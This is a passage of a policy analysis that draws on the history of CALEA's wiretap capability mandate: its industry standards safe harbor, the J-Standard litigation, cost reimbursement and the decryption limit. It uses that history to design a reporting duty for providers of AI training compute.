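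None of the definitions specifies whether the law applies to a data center abroad. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Congress did so for stored data in 2018, when it required US providers to hand over data under their control wherever they keep it. A compute law could use similar language to keep US companies from avoiding the duty by moving training runs abroad, but a company might then have to break the host country's law to comply. Even with that language, the law would not cover a foreign company's data center that serves an American laboratory, unless it applied to anyone who sells to US customers.

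The best single definition of a covered provider is probably the operator of a cluster above a size threshold, because it covers both a hyperscaler's own work and a laboratory. The definition also needs a second part for resellers and for sellers with many smaller clusters, and an explicit rule about location.

### Companies that supply themselves

Congress excluded private networks from CALEA, but the House committee's reasons were specific to those networks, so the exclusion may not be a precedent for leaving out a laboratory that trains models in its own data center. The committee reasoned that bank networks had caused no problem for law enforcement and were not a usual target of surveillance. Agencies could already obtain the financial information on them under the banking laws. The committee also saw good reasons to keep such networks as closed as possible.

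Most of these reasons do not apply to AI. Compute oversight is meant to detect very large training runs, whether they use rented chips or the developer's own. US authorities also have no general power to obtain usage totals, although they have one for bank records. The last reason still applies, because a laboratory has to protect its models from theft, and any new access for outsiders could make this harder. This is an argument for limiting what the law requires, for example to a signed usage total instead of a connection to the laboratory's systems.

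Exempting self-supply would also reward companies for building their own data centers. The FCC made a similar argument in 2005, when it warned that criminals would move to whichever type of broadband it left uncovered. Few companies would spend billions of dollars on a data center just to avoid a reporting duty. But the largest developers have other reasons to build, so the exemption would cover more and more of the most advanced work even if no one tried to evade the law.

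The main argument against covering AI laboratories that run their own compute is that the duty would accomplish less. A cloud company reporting on a customer has no part in the customer's project, but a laboratory would be reporting on itself, and the employee who checked an official demand would work for the company under investigation. Legislators could get similar information by placing the duty directly on AI developers, without classifying them as compute providers.

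A duty on developers is hard to enforce, however, because an authority has to know that a company is training a large model before it can check whether the company has reported it. A data center that draws 140 megawatts is much harder to hide than a training run. If its operator had to register, the authority would know where to look, and inspectors could compare the operator's reports with the site's electricity use. Some universities and weather services also have very large computers, so the law would need to distinguish AI clusters from other machines, as Executive Order 14110 tried to do by counting only computing capacity for training AI.

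## Industry standards as proof of compliance

Section 103 of CALEA lists functions but gives no measurements, so a carrier could spend heavily on its switches and still not know whether it had done enough. In section 107, the US Congress let the industry write the details. A carrier "shall be found to be in compliance" with section 103 if it follows a publicly available standard that an industry association, a standard-setting organization or the FCC has adopted for that purpose. Manufacturers get the same protection for their duty under section 106. This safe harbor is valuable because a carrier that falls short may face civil fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Judge Tatel (2000) in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*.

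Carriers do not have to use the industry standard. The *Summary of CALEA Requirements* (2002), which a group from the telecommunications industry's TR45 standards committee wrote for engineers developing later standards, distinguishes equipment that complies with CALEA from equipment that follows the standard. A carrier may work out a different solution with its suppliers, as long as it meets section 103.

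If no standard exists, carriers may introduce new technology, but they must still meet section 103's requirements. An industry therefore cannot avoid the duty by failing to agree on a standard.

A government agency or "any other person" may petition the FCC if the industry issues no standard or if the petitioner believes that a standard is deficient. The FCC may then set requirements by rule. Under section 107(b), its rule must:

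1. achieve what section 103 requires in a cost-effective way;
2. keep communications private and secure if the government has no authority to intercept them;
3. minimize the cost to residential ratepayers;
4. serve the US policy of encouraging new technologies and services;
5. give carriers reasonable time and conditions for the change, and define their duties in the meantime.

### How the industry adopted the J-Standard

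The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998) traces the standard to a subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), which began work in early 1995. Law enforcement agencies took part. In 1996 the FBI gave the subcommittee a document describing the connection it wanted between a carrier's network and an agency's monitoring equipment.

The subcommittee had a final draft by the spring of 1997 and put it to a vote of all participants under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies. The law enforcement participants all voted against it, and it failed. The FBI attached a long critique listing the capabilities it thought were missing. This became the punch list, which had eleven items at first and later nine.

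The subcommittee then made some changes the FBI had asked for but added nothing from the punch list. It also recommended holding the next vote under TIA's own procedures. No law enforcement agency belonged to TIA or to the other industry committee involved, so only companies could vote that fall. They approved the draft unanimously, and the two groups published it in December 1997 as an interim standard, valid for three years.

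The FBI later claimed that the industry's first working draft had contained every item on the punch list. Three civil liberties groups complained that the proceedings had effectively excluded everyone except the industry and law enforcement.

### The rival petitions

In July 1997, before the second vote, the mobile telephone industry's association thought the committee was deadlocked and asked the FCC to adopt the draft. The FCC dismissed that petition once the standard came out, but it received three more in the spring of 1998.

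On March 26 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a privacy group, asked the FCC to remove two provisions, one that gave agencies the location of the antenna tower a mobile phone was using and one that covered data packets. The next day the Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to add the nine punch-list items. On April 2 TIA asked the FCC to decide whether its standard required too much or too little, and to suspend enforcement until then.

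The request about dialed digits shows why the engineering and the law were hard to separate. A suspect who calls a long-distance company through a toll-free number then enters a second number, which his local carrier does not need to route the call. That number travels as tones on the same channel as his voice, so to give it to the police, the carrier has to attach a tone detector that also picks up bank account numbers and other digits that count as content.

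Another item would have the carrier send a message whenever someone joined a conference call, left it or went on hold. Agents who had recorded an incriminating remark could then work out who had been on the line to hear it.

The FCC's *Third Report and Order* settled the petitions in August 1999. The FCC reviewed only the eleven disputed capabilities and left the rest of the standard unchanged. It kept both provisions that CDT opposed and adopted six of the nine punch-list items. Industry and privacy groups challenged six of these eight decisions in court.

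| Disputed capability | What an agency would receive | FCC, 1999 | Court, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialed digits | Digits the suspect enters after a call connects | Added | Vacated | Restored |
| Conference-call changes | Who joins, leaves or goes on hold | Added | Vacated | Restored |
| Suspect's signals | Use of features such as call forwarding and call waiting | Added | Vacated | Restored |
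| Network signals | Busy signals, ringing and message alerts | Added | Vacated | Restored |
| Antenna location | The tower a mobile phone uses at the start and end of a call | Kept | Upheld | Not reopened |
| Packet data | The addresses and contents of data packets | Kept | Upheld | Not reopened |

Nobody challenged two of the additions, the content of conference calls and information on timing. For timing, the FCC required a carrier to send information about a call event within eight seconds at least 95% of the time, and to record the time of the event to within 200 milliseconds. The FCC rejected three items that would have automatically notified agencies that a tap was working, that a delivery line had failed, or that a suspect had changed his telephone features.

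The parties also disputed when call-identifying information is "reasonably available" to a carrier, a term Congress had not defined. The industry's definition in the J-Standard affected how much information the police would receive. It counted information as available if it was present for call processing at a point in the network where the carrier could intercept it. The Justice Department and the FBI objected that carriers could choose those points, and so could limit what they had to deliver. The *Summary of CALEA Requirements* quotes a later edition of the J-Standard, which adds FCC guidance that the carrier must also be able to provide the information without unduly burdensome changes to its network.

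### What the court decided

On August 15, 2000, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the industry's argument that CALEA clearly limits call-identifying information to telephone numbers. But it found that the FCC had not explained why the law required the four punch-list items.

CALEA's definition of call-identifying information uses the terms "origin, direction, destination, or termination", and the J-Standard treated each of them as a telephone number. The FCC had stretched "origin" to cover a tone announcing a waiting call, and had called putting someone on hold a "temporary origin". Judge Tatel objected that the FCC had never identified what was wrong with the industry's definitions. He wrote that Congress had given the industry "the first crack at developing standards", and that letting the FCC change those standards without finding a deficiency would weaken that role.

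The FCC had also failed to assess cost adequately. It relied on manufacturers' estimates that they would earn $916 million from the core standard and another $414 million, or 45% more, from the punch list. It called the cost of each punch-list item "not so exorbitant" as to rule it out, but did not compare the items with cheaper ways of getting the same information or estimate their effect on household telephone bills. When the judges asked whether an increase of 90% would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer supposed it was "a line-drawing exercise".

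The third problem with the dialed-digit requirement was that the FCC had acknowledged the threat to privacy and then required carriers to deliver every digit anyway. Sobel, who represented some of the challengers, describes an alternative the FCC rejected, in which the local carrier could identify the long-distance company and the police could take a pen-register order to that company for the second number. The FCC had objected that such alternatives would be slow and shift costs to the police. Tatel answered that any privacy protection burdens law enforcement to some extent.

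The court upheld the antenna provision. Congress had barred agencies from getting location information with a pen-register order alone, and that limit would have been pointless if call-identifying information never included location. The court was also convinced that the FCC had taken privacy seriously, because the FCC had refused the New York Police Department's request for continuous tracking by triangulation.

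The court left the packet-data requirement in place but corrected the FCC's view of its legal effect. The FCC appeared to think the standard let agencies receive packet contents on weaker authority than the law normally required. Tatel wrote that neither the FCC nor the industry could change what an agency must show to obtain contents. A technical standard therefore cannot lower the legal standard, even when the equipment does not separate contents from the other information in a packet.

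### The FCC's second attempt

The FCC's *Order on Remand* (April 2002) restored all four items and gave carriers until June 30 to provide them. This time the FCC explained its objection to the J-Standard, that it confused the parties to a call with their telephone numbers. A caller is the origin of a call, and the caller's number is only one way to identify that origin. The FCC also redefined "termination" as a party or place at the end of a communication path. If a suspect puts someone on hold, the path from that person ends at the telephone company's switch, which has no number of its own. The industry's own diagrams showed held calls ending there.

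Several companies urged the FCC to defer to the engineers who wrote the standard. The FCC used the standard as its starting point but replied that nothing in the law required deference once someone had challenged the standard. The Justice Department had argued that engineers know how to meet a legal requirement but have no special expertise in deciding what it is. This division of labor is sensible, but it makes the industry's "first crack" less valuable than the court had suggested.

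The FCC interpreted "cost-effective" mainly as a comparison between ways of doing the same thing. When it had no alternatives to compare, it considered the burden on carriers. It found that burden acceptable partly because the government had agreed to pay manufacturers for the necessary software on more than 90% of switches.

### What the process gained and what it cost

The safe harbor worked well for the parts of the standard that nobody disputed. Engineers from competing companies agreed on how carriers should deliver calls and signaling data, and the FCC did not have to design any of it. When the FCC changed the standard in 1999, it sent the drafting back to the TIA subcommittee. By then, law enforcement agencies, carriers and manufacturers all had votes on the subcommittee (FCC 1999). Its deadline was March 30, 2000, and the revised standard appeared in May.

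The right to petition the FCC also gave a say to people who had been left out of the industry's vote. CDT could challenge the standard on the same terms as the FBI, and a court made the FCC answer objections about privacy and cost. The court struck down four required features in 2000, but the FCC restored them in 2002, so the challenge changed the FCC's reasoning more than its list of features. The FCC had set most of the lasting limits in 1999, when it rejected three punch-list items and triangulation.

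The safe harbor delayed compliance. The standard appeared more than three years after Congress passed CALEA, and the FCC took another four years to resolve the 1998 petitions, extending and suspending deadlines along the way. Carriers did not have to provide the punch-list features until more than seven and a half years after enactment. The safe harbor was not the only cause. Several companies told the FCC that the FBI's capacity notice, which came almost two and a half years late, had held up the standard. CDT's *CALEA Background* (2010) attributes the missed 1998 deadline to confusion over the FBI's demands, though CDT was a party to the dispute.

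Engineering work on the disputed features went ahead before the legal questions were settled. The revised standard contained the features three months before the court vacated them. By 2001 five manufacturers had put all six punch-list items into a single software upgrade, and the FCC doubted that removing some of them would save carriers money. The mobile industry's association had warned that the government's payments might lead carriers to adopt features before anyone knew whether they were lawful. A challenge to a technical standard is much less useful if it succeeds after companies have built the system.

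New technology also reopened the argument. CDT lists a July 2007 filing opposing another FBI petition, which sought more surveillance features in internet-based services under the CDMA2000 mobile standard.

### Who could write a standard for compute

A compute standard would have to settle choices that now lead to different results for the same workload. For compute accounting, these include which peak speed to use for each chip, what utilization to assume when nobody has measured it, and how to combine accounts that belong to one customer. A standard for workload reports would specify the fields in each report, such as the customer, period, chip type and chip-hours, and how to express uncertainty about whether the work was training.

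No standards body appears to have adopted such a standard for compute providers by late 2026, though Heim and colleagues called for standardized reports in 2024. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models explain how to estimate training compute from hardware use or from a model's architecture. They are for model developers rather than the companies that rent out chips, but they would be a useful starting point for calculating compute.

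Several organizations could do the work:

| Organization | Why it is a candidate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| TIA | It wrote the J-Standard and also publishes a standard for data center facilities | Measuring AI training is outside its usual work |
| The joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | It has subcommittees for cloud computing and for AI, and national bodies cast the votes | International agreement is slow |
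| Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies | Its members understand large training runs | Companies under oversight would write their own test |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency | It specializes in measurement | It belongs to the Commerce Department, which proposed the 2024 reporting rule and might use the reports |

NIST is probably the best choice to test the methods, for example by measuring how far estimates from billing records differ from actual operation counts. A committee using ANSI's procedures, which require a balance of interests, could then adopt the standard. But if a compute law copied section 107 word for word, a standard from any "industry association" would also qualify, including one whose members all sell or use large amounts of compute.

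Legislators would also have to choose who hears petitions. Under CALEA, the Justice Department could complain about a standard, but the FCC decided whether it was deficient. If the Commerce Department received the compute reports, a different agency should make that decision. That agency could keep CALEA's rule that anyone may petition, so that customers, rival providers, researchers and privacy groups could take part. CDT could see from the published J-Standard what agencies would receive, but an outsider can't tell from a formula how often it gives the wrong answer. A compute law should therefore require providers to publish accuracy test results with the standard, so that petitioners have the evidence they need.

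### Providers that also develop AI

Telephone carriers mostly wanted a cheap standard that did not upset their customers. Some compute providers have a further interest, because they train large models themselves. Google and Microsoft, for instance, would help decide whether the standard covered their own training runs.

Committee members who also develop models could bias a standard without acting in bad faith. A committee has to decide whether to count failed runs, or whether a pause of several weeks divides one run into two. There are reasonable technical arguments on both sides of each choice, and these members would have a reason to find the narrower definition more convincing. They could also favor detailed reporting that a large company can automate and a small competitor cannot, or report fields that reveal a rival's plans to the cloud company it rents from.

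Excluding providers that develop models from the committee would be a mistake, since they know the most about how large training runs behave. A better rule would divide the votes among these providers, other providers, customers, and independent experts, and let no group approve a standard alone. It should also prevent the committee from changing its voting procedures after a draft fails. The telephone industry made such a change in 1997, and the vote that followed was unanimous, but the standard was then litigated for several years.

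### An imagined petition

Suppose a law requires compute providers to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train one model, and the same rule covers the providers' own models. An industry committee adopts a standard that assumes 40% utilization and counts only jobs that update a model's parameters. The standard leaves out the compute used to generate practice attempts during reinforcement learning, because this looks like ordinary inference.

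A developer spends 60 million chip-hours on jobs that update parameters and another 40 million on generating attempts. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. Under the standard, the total is 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider reports nothing. If the generating chips achieved only 10% utilization, they would add 1.44 × 10^25 and bring the total to about 1.01 × 10^26, above the threshold.

A group of university researchers petitions the agency, arguing that the law's phrase "to train one model" covers the attempts because they exist only to train the model. The committee replies that engineers call this work inference and that a provider cannot reliably tell it apart from a chatbot answering customers.

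The agency would first have to say what is deficient about the standard. It might find that the committee had defined training by the type of calculation, whereas the law refers to its purpose. It would then apply criteria like those in section 107(b):

- **Cost:** The agency compares two remedies. Providers could install software to classify every job, or they could ask customers to declare the chip-hours they spent generating training data. The declaration is cheaper, and providers could check it against their billing records, though a dishonest customer might still call the work a chatbot.
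- **Confidentiality:** The customer declares a total for each model and hands over no code, data or practice attempts.
- **Small customers:** They take the place of CALEA's residential ratepayers. The agency exempts everyone who uses less than about 28 million chip-hours, the minimum for reaching the threshold on these chips.
- **New technology:** The rule applies to any method of generating training data, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding a particular technique.
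- **Time:** Providers get six months to change their forms, and they follow the old standard until then.

The agency orders the change and sends the wording back to the committee. Meanwhile, an association of cloud customers files its own petition, because the standard also requires hourly usage logs when the law requires only totals. A competitor could use hourly logs to learn when a developer started its next model, so the agency removes that requirement from the standard.

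If the committee sued, a court could still require the agency to explain its reasoning and compare the costs, as one did in 2000. But judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so they would decide for themselves what "to train one model" means. Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by defining the phrase in the statute.

A four-year wait like the one that followed the 1998 petitions would do more damage with AI compute, because developers would have trained several generations of models under the deficient standard. The law could give the agency a deadline, such as six months. It could also require providers to keep billing records while a petition is pending. Good records would let a provider recalculate a total and send a late report, whereas a carrier cannot intercept a call it missed.

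## Who pays, and how long providers get

Whether a carrier had to pay for the changes CALEA required depended mainly on when it had installed the equipment. The US Congress set the cutoff at January 1, 1995, about ten weeks after the act became law. Sections 104(e) and 109 cover four cases.

| Case | Who pays | If the government does not agree to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in use by January 1, 1995 | The Attorney General may agree to pay all reasonable costs | Once the carrier has asked for payment, the equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces it, significantly upgrades it or makes another major modification |
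| Newer equipment, if compliance is reasonably achievable | The carrier | The carrier must still comply |
| Newer equipment, if compliance is not reasonably achievable | The Attorney General may agree to pay the extra cost of making it achievable | The carrier counts as compliant |
| Capacity for more simultaneous interceptions, whatever the equipment's age | The Attorney General may agree to pay reasonable costs | The carrier counts as complying with the capacity notice |

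If the Attorney General declined a carrier's request to pay for interception software on a switch installed in 1992, the carrier could lawfully leave the switch as it was. If the carrier replaced the switch in 1999, the new one had to comply at the carrier's expense.

When the government did pay, it could cover the direct costs of developing and installing a feature and of training staff to use it. If the feature also had a commercial use, the government could pay only the extra cost of adapting it for surveillance.

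### The reasonably achievable test

A carrier that wants relief for newer equipment has to petition the FCC, which has a year to decide. The FCC must determine whether compliance would cause "significant difficulty or expense" for the carrier or its users. It must consider ten factors listed in section 109(b) and may add others. Four are about money: household telephone rates, cost-effective ways of complying, the effect on the nature and cost of the equipment, and the carrier's financial resources. The FCC must also consider public safety and national security, the privacy of communications the government may not intercept, the operation of the equipment, competition, and the policy of encouraging new services. The tenth is how far the design of the equipment had progressed before 1995.

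The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2006) made this test hard to pass. The FCC gave extra weight to national security and public safety, and required a carrier to show that every possible solution would cause significant difficulty or expense. The carrier had to document its negotiations with manufacturers and outside firms, and could not rely only on the lack of a standard or product. A small rural carrier that could not afford a wide search might need to present only one genuine solution. Each petition cost $5,200 to file, and the FCC refused to let small carriers file jointly because their equipment and finances differed.

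A carrier whose petition succeeded could ask the Justice Department for money and was treated as compliant if the department refused, but it got no extra time.

By March 2006 the FCC had never granted relief under section 109, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). This is weak evidence that compliance was affordable, because carriers had the easier option of seeking more time under a different section, which the FCC had granted to hundreds of them.

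### What the government spent

Before CALEA passed, industry estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, while the FBI's director estimated $500 million to $1 billion. Congress authorized $500 million, the bottom of the FBI's range. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) cites a congressional study that found little formal engineering analysis behind either side's figures.

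An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later. The first appropriation came on September 30, 1996, almost two years after the act. The compliance fund eventually received $499.6 million, including $42.6 million from other government accounts. But about $397 million of this arrived in fiscal years 2000 and 2001, after the original compliance deadline.

The FBI spent most of the money on software. It bought nationwide licenses from switch manufacturers such as Nortel and Lucent, so that carriers using their switches could get the interception features free. The manufacturers first asked for $734 million and settled for about $447 million. The licenses covered newer switches as well as old ones, so the government also paid for software that carriers would otherwise have had to buy.

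Carriers still had to install and activate the software, at extra cost. In September 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers a total of $4.5 million to do this on 1,825 switches, or about $2,500 each. At that price, activating all 11,742 pre-1995 wireline switches the FBI had counted by 2004 would have cost about $29 million. The real total would probably have been higher, because only 39% of those switches had the software loaded and other carriers wanted higher payments. One asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified.

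The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reports that the FBI had spent $451.7 million on licenses and $7.5 million on deployment, activation and testing. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007, which left $5,037 in the fund. The auditors could not judge whether the license prices were reasonable, because the manufacturers had refused to give the FBI adequate cost data.

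In 2006 the FBI could only estimate how many switches complied with CALEA. It estimated that carriers had activated the software needed to comply on 10% to 20% of wireline switches, 50% of older wireless switches and 90% of newer ones. These figures partly relied on the assumption that carriers had complied if they had stopped asking for extensions. Nobody had a complete list of carriers, and the law did not require carriers to report their progress.

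Five wireline carriers also told the auditors that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones (39%) did. One carrier had activated none of its 1,900 older switches. Carriers with unfinished work on older switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay. Compliance was much higher in the carriers' figures than in the FBI's estimate, but newer equipment was further ahead in both.

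The delay may not have harmed many investigations. When the auditors asked the FBI for evidence of interceptions that had failed because of it, the FBI had none. By 2006 almost 90% of interceptions were on wireless systems, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General advised the FBI to reconsider before spending more on wireline switches. However, police did not have to report wiretaps they never attempted, and some local agencies told the auditors that they did not seek a court order if they knew the carrier could not comply.

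### Deadlines and extensions

CALEA gave carriers four years to build the required capabilities. The dates below come from the act, the 2006 audit and Figliola.

| Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|
| CALEA, 1994 | October 25, 1998 |
| FCC, September 1998 | June 30, 2000, because carriers could not yet buy equipment that met the J-Standard |
| FCC, August 1999 | September 30, 2001, for the punch list and packet data |
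| FCC, 2001 and 2002 | November 19, 2001, for packet data and June 30, 2002, for the punch list |
| Extensions for individual carriers, from 2000 | June 2002, then June 2004, then June 2006 |
| FCC, 2005 and 2006 | May 14, 2007, for broadband and interconnected VoIP |

The individual extensions came from section 107(c), which allows up to two years at a time if a carrier cannot reasonably comply using the available technology, with no limit on the number of extensions. From January 2000 the FBI supported requests from carriers that gave it a schedule and started with the places where police did the most surveillance. A carrier could then add the interception software during its normal upgrades, which reduced the cost. About 1,400 carriers with 10,784 switches asked for extensions in the first round, and about 400 carriers with 1,287 switches asked in 2004.

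The FBI later complained that repeated extensions were delaying compliance, although it had helped design the arrangement. It also told the auditors that it could not take carriers to court. Old switches counted as compliant until the government paid, and extensions covered newer ones.

In 2006 the FCC tried to prevent the same thing from happening with broadband. It ruled that extensions were available only for equipment deployed before October 25, 1998, which excluded most broadband equipment. It also refused to restart the 18-month period it had set in 2005, so broadband and VoIP companies, including small ones, had about a year left. The FCC expected that some companies could comply with software alone. It required progress reports and claimed the power to penalize a carrier for lacking the capability, even before the carrier received a wiretap order.

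The FCC also confirmed that carriers generally had to pay for equipment installed after January 1, 1995. Figliola notes that it declined to create a national surcharge to recover these costs.

### What the cost rule encouraged

The offer to pay for old equipment made the mandate easier for carriers to accept, because they did not have to spend their own money on switches bought before the law existed. It also helped get the software built, since manufacturers had a buyer. But it did not prevent disputes. Industry groups sued in 1998 over how the FBI had defined equipment "installed or deployed" by the cutoff date, and lost in 2000. Three carriers' proposals for installing the software totaled more than the entire $500 million.

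The rule also gave carriers a reason to postpone upgrades. A carrier could lawfully leave an old switch as it was, at no expense, but lost its exemption if it significantly upgraded the switch. The FBI began trying to define a significant upgrade in 1998 and published a further proposal in 2001, so for years carriers could not be sure which upgrades would end the exemption. There does not seem to be direct evidence that carriers postponed upgrades because of the rule.

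The cutoff date also came too early. The industry did not publish the J-Standard until December 1997, so for almost three years carriers bought equipment they would have to modify at their own expense, without knowing exactly what changes it would need. The FBI's licenses later relieved them of some of that cost.

The FBI also made the mistake of paying for the licenses whether or not carriers ever activated the software, and it had little money left for activation. Paying part of the price only when a switch passed a test would have given manufacturers and carriers a reason to finish the work.

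### Old chips and new chips

A compute law could also exempt equipment that providers already owned, but the exemption would probably matter for less time than CALEA's did. Telephone switches last for decades. In the FBI's count, wireline switches from before 1995 still outnumbered newer ones by four to one. AI chips become outdated much faster. NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and large cloud companies have generally depreciated servers over five or six years.

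If a law with CALEA's four-year lead time had passed when the A100 came out, providers would have had to comply by the year Blackwell arrived. Providers have expanded so quickly that most of the chips in use by then would have been bought after the law passed. The government could therefore exempt chips bought before a cutoff date and wait for providers to retire them, instead of paying to modify them. Old chips can still train large models, though, so the law should end the exemption on a fixed date, perhaps six years after the cutoff.

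CALEA ended its exemption for older equipment when a carrier made a "major modification". That test would be difficult to apply to a data center that adds and replaces machines every month. It would be simpler to apply a hardware requirement to each chip installed after a cutoff date. Requirements to identify customers and keep usage records do not depend on a chip's age, so they could apply to every chip from the start.

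The lead time should also vary with the capability. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, providers would have had one year to develop a program for identifying customers, according to Mondaq. Usage reports based on billing records could probably start within a year after a standard is published. Four years would be unnecessarily long for either, but too short for tamper-resistant meters inside chips, which might take up to eight years to develop and deploy widely.

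If a capability needs a technical standard, the lead time should start when the standard is published. Legislators would also need to set a latest start date, such as two years after enactment, so that the industry could not gain time by failing to agree on a standard. If there were still no standard by then, the regulator could issue a temporary one.

### What compute oversight might cost

The $500 million that Congress authorized in 1994 would be a small sum for today's largest providers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports the four companies' combined capital spending plans after their first-quarter results. CALEA's authorization is about 0.07% of that amount, or roughly 0.15% after adjusting for inflation. This comparison doesn't measure what compliance would cost, and the $725 billion includes buildings and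 equipment unrelated to AI. But the comparison suggests that these companies could pay for a modest mandate themselves.

The number of smaller companies covered could have a larger effect on the total cost. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* reports the Commerce Department's estimate that its 2024 proposal would directly affect about 25 main IaaS providers. The department's upper estimate also included almost 2,000 resellers. If each main provider needed 20 compliance employees and each reseller needed one, at $150,000 per employee per year, the main providers would spend $75 million a year and the resellers about $300 million. The resellers would then bear four-fifths of the cost.

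Hardware features could cost more than staff if they slowed the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips produces about $1.75 billion of computing a year. A feature that slowed it by 1% would waste $17.5 million of that, compared with $3 million for the 20 compliance employees. A compute version of the reasonably achievable test should count lost performance as well as the price of the feature.

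The test would work well for customer records, which a provider can improve on its own, but badly for meters inside chips, which only the chip maker can build. The FCC expected a carrier to look for its own solution if manufacturers had none. A compute provider could not do that for a chip meter, so the chip maker's duty would need a separate deadline.

If the government paid for hardware features, it would face the same problem as the FBI, because a few manufacturers would be selling something their customers were legally required to have. Legislators could make access to the manufacturer's cost data a condition of payment and withhold part of the price until the feature worked. They should not make basic duties depend on payment, because under CALEA's rule for old equipment, a provider would be excused from knowing who its largest customers were if public money ran short.

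Answering individual requests is a separate expense. Police already reimburse carriers for the reasonable cost of carrying out each wiretap, but the FBI has not always paid on time. The Los Angeles Times' *Unpaid bills by FBI tie knots in its wiretaps* describes an audit that found five FBI field offices had paid more than half of 990 surveillance bills late. Some carriers disconnected the lines that delivered the results, and the FBI lost evidence. A fee for each compute query would discourage unnecessary requests, but the law should require providers to keep answering while they collect late payments.

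### Payment, exemption or outside help for small providers

A law that applied only to operators of very large clusters would leave out most small companies. Small resellers are harder to leave out, because a developer can split its purchases among them. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the Commerce Department asked for comments on how its proposal would affect small businesses.

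The department's own approach let each provider adapt its program to its size, products and risks. This would save a small company from copying Amazon's procedures but would also create uncertainty. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* warns that the department could reject a program that met every specific requirement if the program did not address heightened risks. A small company without its own lawyers would probably prefer a fixed list of steps that guaranteed compliance, as CALEA's safe harbor did.

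An exemption could therefore cover only resellers with no large customers, which would only need to track how much each customer bought. A reseller with a large customer could afford to check that customer. Nine million chip-hours at $2 each would bring in $18 million, so even a $50,000 investigation would cost less than 0.3% of the revenue. There seems to be little reason for taxpayers to cover that cost.

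The reseller might still lack the expertise to do the work. In 2006 the FCC allowed carriers to hire a "trusted third party", an outside firm that connects to a carrier's network, processes wiretap orders and delivers the results to the police. The companies that commented on the plan disagreed about whether it would save money. The Justice Department feared that carriers would use such firms to pass costs on to the police. The FCC kept the carrier responsible for delivering the information on time and protecting its customers' privacy.

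The FCC also suggested comparing the options by present value, which converts future payments into today's money. Suppose a compute reseller could pay an outside firm $40,000 a year, or build its own system for $250,000 and run it for $20,000 a year. Over ten years at a 5% interest rate, the present value of the costs would be about $309,000 for the outside firm and $404,000 for the reseller's own system. The outside firm would be cheaper even before counting the risk that a rule change makes the reseller's system obsolete.

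Outside firms are therefore probably the best option for small resellers with large customers. If the law allowed a firm serving many resellers to combine their records, it could also notice when one developer was buying from several of them. But the firm would then hold information about competing companies, which would make it a target for thieves. The law could limit this risk by having each reseller keep its own detailed usage records and share only customers' identities and chip-hour totals with the outside firm.

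## Limits on dictating design and on decryption

Section 103(b) of CALEA puts two limits on the capability mandate. Under section 103(b)(1), law enforcement agencies have no authority to require "any specific design" of equipment, services or features, or to prohibit a company from adopting one. Under section 103(b)(3), a carrier does not have to decrypt a subscriber's communication, or make sure the government can, unless the carrier provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt" it.

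CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a suspect's calls only if it sold him the encrypted service and kept a usable key. If he bought a scrambling telephone from an electronics shop, the carrier must still deliver his calls to the police, but it may deliver them scrambled because it did not provide the encryption. It may also deliver them scrambled if it sold him the encrypted service but only he has the key.

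The design limit covers more companies than the capability mandate does. It protects every provider of a wire or electronic communication service, as well as equipment manufacturers and support companies. But it limits only what law enforcement agencies may demand under CALEA. The FCC can still set technical requirements after a petition, and the US Congress can require a particular design in another law.

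### The bargain of 1994

The government had wanted much more than CALEA requires. A senator said in the Congressional Record's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992) that the government sought "trap doors into all encryption technology" that targets of investigations might use. At House hearings, industry representatives had opposed restrictions on encryption.

Early versions of the wiretap bill would also have kept companies from introducing any service that the police could not tap. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the final bill did "the exact opposite". A court could bar a new service only if the police had no reasonable alternative and the carrier could reasonably have made the service tappable. The committee wanted to excuse carriers when the total cost of compliance was "wholly out of proportion"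 to its usefulness.

In return, law enforcement gained requirements it could enforce. It had previously relied on nonbinding recommendations from a joint committee with the telephone companies. FBI Director Freeh testified that the bill would give agencies no more and no less access than they had before, and the House committee intended the capability requirements as "both a floor and a ceiling".

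Because the law left design to the carriers, the police might not be able to get all of a subscriber's calls from one company. The subscriber's carrier had to isolate a forwarded call that passed through its own network, but if the call went directly to another company, the carrier only had to let the police find out which company had it. The House committee accepted this and wrote that it was not guaranteeing "one-stop shopping". A carrier also did not have to make every component tappable, as long as the police could intercept each communication somewhere in its network.

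The committee wrote that a carrier could sell a service it was unable to decrypt, and that it did not intend the bill as a step toward a ban on encryption. It did not address the Clipper Chip or key escrow, a system in which a third party keeps a copy of each key for the government. Congress therefore decided when a carrier had to decrypt, but not whether the government should have other means of access to strongly encrypted communications.

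Congress did not define what it means to "possess" the information needed to decrypt. A carrier might not have a key but be able to capture one by changing its software. The wording favors the carrier in that case, because it refers to information the carrier has, not information it could obtain. It also gives carriers a reason not to keep keys, since a carrier without them has no duty to decrypt.

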